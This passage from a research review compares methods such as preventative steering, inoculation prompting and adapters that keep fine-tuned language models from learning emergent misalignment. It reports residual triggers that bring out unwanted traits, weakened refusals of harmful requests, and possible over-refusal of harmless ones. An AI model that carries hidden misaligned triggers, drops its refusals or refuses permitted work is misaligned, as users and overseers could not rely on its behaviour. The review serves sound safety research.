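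The tests for triggers covered Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, with three combinations of wanted and unwanted traits. Two used a dataset of dangerous advice on extreme sports, and the third taught the model to write in capitals. None of the test prompts asked for the unwanted trait. They negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords, or placed the model in the same field, for example as a salesperson in an adventure sports shop. Each model gave 40 answers to each of 48 questions.

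Models trained with inoculation prompts showed the unwanted trait under all four kinds of prompt, while the plain adapter produced no new triggers. Two variants that learn a gate to set how strongly the frozen adapter applies to each token did worse than the plain adapter. The simpler one left weak triggers in one combination. The other, which also uses the gate to weaken the second LoRA, left clear triggers in two combinations, though they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting. With a gate, how much of the trait the adapter supplies depends on the text, which may give the model something to associate with the trait.

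Prompts written by hand can miss triggers, so Riché and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that searches for harmful behaviour automatically, to hold 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. They pooled the 50 most harmful user prompts from each model's conversations and tried all of them on every model. These prompts did not significantly raise misalignment in the adapter-trained models above the original model's level. They call this weak evidence that triggers are absent or much reduced.

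Discarding the adapter doesn't rule out every kind of dependence. In several experiments, attaching an adapter for an unrelated trait still reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, which suggests that a model can tie what it learns to the presence of an adapter. Models also still showed the unwanted trait when explicitly asked to after every method, and to a lesser degree after fine-tuning on harmless data. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning itself weakens some of the model's trained refusals.

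These results may apply to steering because discarding a vector, like discarding an adapter, removes the main thing the model could have associated with the trait. Riché and colleagues included preventative steering and concept ablation in an extended version of the prompt test and say the conclusions are similar. They do not discuss the triggers of either method separately, so it is unclear whether a steered model behaves more like the adapter-trained models or the inoculated ones. The automated search covered unprotected, inoculated and adapter-trained models, but not steered ones.

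A limited search found no experiment in which researchers put the vector back into a steered model after training to see how much of the trait returns. It also found none in which they fine-tuned a steered model again without the vector, or looked for triggers in a model trained with the BLOCK-EM penalty. Putting the vector back would require no new training, only more test questions on existing models.

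## What the interventions cost in skills, task learning and refusals

An intervention that keeps a model from acquiring a trait can also damage its general knowledge, impair its learning of the intended task, or change how it answers dangerous requests. Most checks have covered only general knowledge, which preventative steering leaves almost unchanged. The effect of preventative steering on task learning ranges from no effect to preventing the model from learning the task at all. In one audit, preventative steering lowered compliance with dangerous requests by up to 85 percentage points while general knowledge stayed about the same.

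### General knowledge

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the standard test of general knowledge, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Within each series of runs on one model and one trait, the scores varied by at most 2.1 points. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly.

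Steering at inference time does more damage than steering during training. In the work that introduced preventative steering, subtracting a vector while the model generated answers lowered MMLU scores substantially, while adding it during training did not. In the audit, subtracting the hallucination vector from the original Llama model at strength 3 lowered coherence to 40%. Coherence stayed above 89% in the other five combinations of model and trait.

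An unchanged MMLU score is no evidence that a model learned the fine-tuning task or still refuses dangerous requests. MMLU tests subjects the model learned before fine-tuning, so a model that learned nothing from the fine-tuning data would score as well as one that learned all of it. It also contains no dangerous requests, so a model could stop refusing them without its score dropping.

For projection, even the effect on general capability is unknown, because Nadaf did not test it on the model he protected by projecting out his subspace. The model's answers were coherent, but a model can write coherently and still have lost knowledge.

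### New facts

Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it facts, and this can make it hallucinate more. Before fine-tuning, the model gives a low probability to true facts that were not in its training data, just as it does to invented ones. Training it to state those true facts can therefore make it more likely to state invented ones too.

The developers of preventative steering tested this in 2025 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and turned each one into 20 question-and-answer conversations. Fine-tuning on these conversations raised accuracy on reworded questions about the facts from about 6% to 93%. The starting accuracy was above zero because a model can guess some later events from earlier ones. Fine-tuning also raised the hallucination score.

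Steering during training and subtracting the vector at inference both brought hallucination back down to the original model's score of about 20. Steering did so at strength 1.25 and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%, while subtraction did so at strength 2.0 and left accuracy at 37%. Of the 87 points that ordinary fine-tuning gained, steering kept 73 and subtraction kept 31. Because both models hallucinate equally often, the difference in accuracy is a fair measure of how much more subtraction loses. Subtraction probably loses more because it acts on every answer, including correct statements of newly learned facts.

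Steering removed the extra hallucination in the fact-learning experiment, which is surprising because it barely reduced the trait in Grant and colleagues' experiments. The training data may explain the difference. Grant and colleagues trained the model directly to hallucinate by using made-up answers, whereas the fact-learning experiment used true answers and hallucination was a side effect. The fact-learning experiment also added the vector at every layer instead of at one, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

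### Harmless training data

A company that fine-tunes models for customers would probably have to steer every run, because it cannot tell which datasets would give the model a bad trait. The side effects of steering on harmless data therefore matter as much as the benefits on harmful data.

The same team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical answers and, separately, on the model's own answers. Neither dataset induced malice, sycophancy or hallucination. With steering, MMLU hardly changed and malice stayed at zero, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their modest original levels to about zero.

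The toy model with one number predicts this fall. If fitting the data requires no change in the trait, the loss is ½(w + ε)², and training stops at w = −ε. The weights then cancel the vector, so removing it leaves the model with less of the trait than it started with. Less hallucination seems beneficial, but a model pushed below its original level might decline questions it could have answered, and one pushed below its original level of sycophancy might contradict users who are right. The team scored only the traits and MMLU, which would reveal neither problem.

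Kaczér and colleagues tested whether models can still learn harmless tasks that differ sharply from their earlier behaviour. The first task was algebra at four levels of difficulty. The lowest level uses operators with their usual meanings, and the other three swap the meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. The second task was answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that developers rarely include in this kind of training. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

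| Training | Ordinary algebra | Swapped operators, hardest tier | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| Steering with the malice vector, strength 5 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.9 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |

Steering did not harm learning of swapped operators or Faroese, and it improved results on Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues saw this gain again when they repeated the runs with other random seeds. Under the KL penalty, which discourages predictions that differ from the original model's, the model failed to learn swapped operators, scoring 1% or less on all three swapped tiers. Reading a plus sign as multiplication requires predictions to which the original model assigns very low probability, so the penalty blocks learning of the task. The Faroese result under the KL penalty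 shows that the penalty does not block every new skill.

### A harmless habit in harmful data

The same training answers can also teach both a harmless lesson and a bad trait, as with Grant and colleagues' malicious answers in capital letters. A perfectly selective method would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be malicious.

| Protection | Answers in capitals | Malice score |
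|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 91.9 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 50.8% | 37.5 |
| Three inoculation prompts | 54.8% | 31.5 |
| Steering at strength 3 or more, or one prompt | Blocked | Nearly eliminated |

Neither method is very selective on this test. Steering at strength 2 prevented 59% of the malice and about half of the capitals.

For their main comparison, Grant and colleagues chose the smallest bank of prompts that let the model learn at least half of the capitals, then the steering strength that came closest to it. The threshold of one half is a judgement. A developer who needed the model to learn 90% of a harmless lesson would have to steer more weakly and accept more malice.

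It is unclear why steering with a malice vector stops a model from learning to write in capitals but not from learning swapped operators or Faroese. The model may come to associate everything it learns with the vector, and so lose the habit when the vector is removed. But then it should also fail on the algebra and the Faroese, where steering did no harm even at strength 5. Capitals may instead suffer because they appear in the same answers as the malice. The results don't rule out either explanation, because Kaczér and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher than the other group and one pass through the data instead of three.

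### Reinforcement learning

Steering did serious damage in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested it in this setting and on models with more than 14 billion parameters. A limited search missed these experiments and found no others of either kind.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K. The model made four attempts at each problem, and a judge model rewarded correct answers in the required format. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three random seeds, was as follows:

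| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With the malice vector, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| With the malice vector, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| With a weak KL penalty (weight 0.1) | 87.7% |
| With a strong KL penalty (weight 1.0) | 61.3% |

At strength 1, steering eliminated the whole gain from training, and at strength 5 it left the model much worse than before training. The standard deviation between seeds was about 10 points in both steered conditions, but both scored below ordinary training by much more than that.

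Adding a vector probably harms reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. In ordinary fine-tuning, the correct answers are in the data, and a vector that disturbs the activations does not change them. In reinforcement learning, a vector that makes the attempts worse also lowers the rewards, so the model has little to learn from. The reward curves for one seed fit this explanation, as the reward collapsed when Kaczér and colleagues added the vector. The inoculation prompt, which asked the model to be an evil, malicious assistant, did not harm its maths, so a model can still learn to solve problems when told to be malicious.

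The maths problems were harmless, so the experiment measures only the side effects of steering, not whether steering would stop a flawed grader from teaching a model to misbehave. At the strengths tested, the side effects would probably rule out using steering anyway.

### The narrow task

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, the narrow task the model is trained on is itself harmful, such as giving dangerous medical advice, so a model's failure to learn it hurts hardly anyone. Researchers measure how well the model learns it because it stands in for legitimate tasks that resemble the trait, such as writing insecure code as test material for security engineers.

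By this measure, Nadaf's projection failed completely, although his adherence score and misalignment rate are not independent because both come from the same alignment ratings. In his experiments, adherence stayed high only when protection failed. With the filter on the weight gradient, for example, adherence was 0.819, compared with 0.902 without protection.

Nadaf measured the effect on one skill that is harmless in itself and that a novelist might want, portraying a competent bad character on request. When he stopped the LoRA from writing into a subspace built from three misaligned models, the model's margin in favour of such answers fell from 9.31 to 3.50. The same constraint on a random subspace left the margin at 9.56, so the damage was specific to the misaligned subspace. This is evidence that a model uses some of the same structure to play a villain and to become one, at least in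 the weights of this one model.

Kaczér and colleagues measured narrow adherence on four datasets, using 30 held-out questions from each. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B, first to general questions and then to questions on the training topic. A good method lowers the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The steering strength was 5, and each result comes from a single run.

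| Training data | No protection | Steering | Inoculation prompt | KL penalty | Selected good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.9 / 53.2 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

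Models fine-tuned with steering still learned the narrow task when it was writing insecure code, but learned much less of it when it was giving one of the three kinds of bad advice. The loss was greater on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, where steering cut bad medical advice from 64.3% to 3.2% and bad legal advice from 31.3% to 0.9%, but insecure code only from 56.7% to 46.3%.

These scores have the same weakness as Nadaf's, but the code results show that adherence need not fall along with misalignment. Insecure code is probably easier to keep because a model can write it without sounding malicious, whereas harmful advice is close to what the malice vector represents. If so, the amount of the lesson lost to steering depends on how much the lesson resembles the trait, and a developer teaching something close to the trait should expect to lose part of the lesson.

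### Refusals

Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The auditors measured refusals with HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which score how far a model carries out harmful requests, and with the unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. The table gives the HarmBench attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out, without steering and with steering at strength 3. The last column gives the score after steering for the trait that the vector represents.

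| Trait in the data and the vector | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
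| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

The hallucination vector cut attack success by 39 to 85 points but left most of the hallucination in place. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96 on all three models. The vector thus affected refusals, which it was not meant to change, more than hallucination. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at strength 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at strength 3.

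Steering may have increased refusals of dangerous requests partly by preventing damage from fine-tuning. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data had far higher attack success than models trained on the sycophancy data, such as 61% against 8% on Llama. Training on made-up answers therefore seems to have weakened the models' refusals. The auditors favour this explanation for much of the effect. They ran the three tests only on fine-tuned models, so their results do not show whether steering brought refusals back to the original level or raised them above it.

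The vector might also contain a tendency to answer instead of declining. It was built by contrasting made-up answers with honest ones, and an honest answer to a question about something that doesn't exist often amounts to declining. Adding such a vector during training would make the weights compensate by declining more often. The malice vector for Qwen3-4B had a similar problem and turned out to separate answering from refusing. If this is the cause, the steered models may also refuse harmless requests. XSTest was designed to detect this, but the auditors report only its unsafe prompts, on which a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The steered models did not refuse everything, since at the higher strengths Qwen2.5-7B still complied with 25–30% of the unsafe prompts and Qwen2.5-14B with 37–43%.

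Steering with the sycophancy vector had mixed effects on refusals. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Differences this small could be noise, since each figure comes from a single run. The Qwen2.5-14B results are more worrying. Compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%, although the HarmBench score did not change and the StrongREJECT score improved from 67% to 61%.

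None of these shifts showed up in MMLU or coherence scores. The audit covers two traits but not malice, which most of the other experiments steer against, so it is unknown whether a malice vector affects refusals in the same way.

### Comparing methods at equal suppression

Almost every method has a setting, such as the steering strength or the weight of a penalty, that trades off protection against side effects. A method can seem to have few side effects because its developers set it weakly, so a fair comparison measures side effects when all the methods suppress the trait equally well. Three groups have made broad comparisons, and each ranked its own method first.

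| Study | What the model should keep | Ranked first | Preventative steering | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczér and colleagues | The narrow bad task, and separate harmless tasks | Selected good data | Prevents misalignment well, but loses the narrow task and fails in reinforcement learning | Blocks swapped-operator algebra |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | The narrow bad task | BLOCK-EM | Behind BLOCK-EM | Behind BLOCK-EM |
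| Riché and colleagues | A harmless habit, such as answering in French | Inoculation adapters | Among the best of the older methods | Worst |

Kaczér and colleagues add selected instruction data equal to 5% of the training set. They leave out refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method and steering suppress broad misalignment about equally, so their side effects can be compared directly. The selected data preserved learning of the narrow task on all four datasets, while steering preserved it on one. Steering produced fewer incoherent answers to general questions, 2–6% compared with 11–15% for the selected data.

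When Qwen2.5-32B was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, misalignment was 7.9% with the selected data and 0.4% with steering, so the two methods' side effects are not comparable at that size. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding 50% extra data instead of 5% closed much of the gap. Their ranking also does not account for the risk that mixing in good data hides misalignment instead of preventing it.

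Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran BLOCK-EM and four rivals, including steering and the KL penalty, at a range of strengths over six kinds of harmful data. They plotted each result as a point with two coordinates:

reduction in misalignment = (M₀ − M) / M₀

change in adherence = (A − A₀) / A₀

Here M and A are the protected model's misalignment and narrow adherence, and M₀ and A₀ are those of an unprotected model. For example, if protection lowered misalignment from 40% to 10% and adherence from 50% to 45% (invented numbers), the point would lie at a relative misalignment reduction of 0.75 and a relative adherence change of −0.10. Plotting each method at many strengths shows how much adherence it loses for the same reduction in misalignment. BLOCK-EM preserved more narrow adherence than the methods it was compared with at similar reductions in misalignment.

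The design is sound, but it favours BLOCK-EM in one respect. The only task learning it measures is learning to give bad advice or write insecure code, and a malice vector naturally suppresses bad advice. BLOCK-EM's features come from a model that such advice had already misaligned, and some versions of the search also tested how well features spared the narrow task. Building a malice vector from prompts doesn't use this information.

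Riché and colleagues object to this kind of test. When a model should learn a narrow bad habit but not its broader form, any method that limits how far training spreads will do well, most clearly a KL penalty on unrelated text. But developers usually want what a model learns to spread. They therefore built nine set-ups in which both the wanted and the unwanted trait should spread to new topics. In one, they translated dangerous advice on extreme sports into French and trained Qwen2.5-7B on it, aiming for a model that answers in French on every topic without becoming misaligned. Other set-ups pair sycophancy, hate speech or a poetic style with habits such as adding academic references or stating a level of confidence. The models range from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

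Averaged over the nine set-ups, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than steering or inoculation prompting did. Gating the frozen adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. Gating both adapters kept about as much of the wanted trait as unprotected training and suppressed the unwanted one about as strongly as steering. Concept ablation did worse than all of these, and the KL penalty did worst, even with the best of three weights chosen for each set-up.

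Three of the set-ups used traits that a prompt cannot bring out in the original model. In one, the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was for the model to learn French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting relies on a prompt that brings out the trait, so it was among the weakest methods in these set-ups. Steering worked in two of the three but did not reduce sycophancy in the third, which used a model without instruction training. The adapters worked at least partially in all three.

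Riché and colleagues say that their confidence intervals are too wide for firm conclusions beyond these nine set-ups. Steering was also at a disadvantage because they fixed its strength at 5, although they tried vectors made from up to three prompts. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, steering strength largely determined how much of a trait and how much of a harmless habit remained, so testing a single strength shows only one point on the trade-off. Inoculation prompting probably got a fairer test, since Riché and his co-author Daniel Tan had helped to introduce it.

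Grant and colleagues' comparison is the closest to neutral because they propose no method of their own, although one of them, Victor Gillioz, also co-wrote a paper that introduced inoculation prompting. They compare only steering and inoculation, which performed about equally well when the loss in capital letters was roughly equal.
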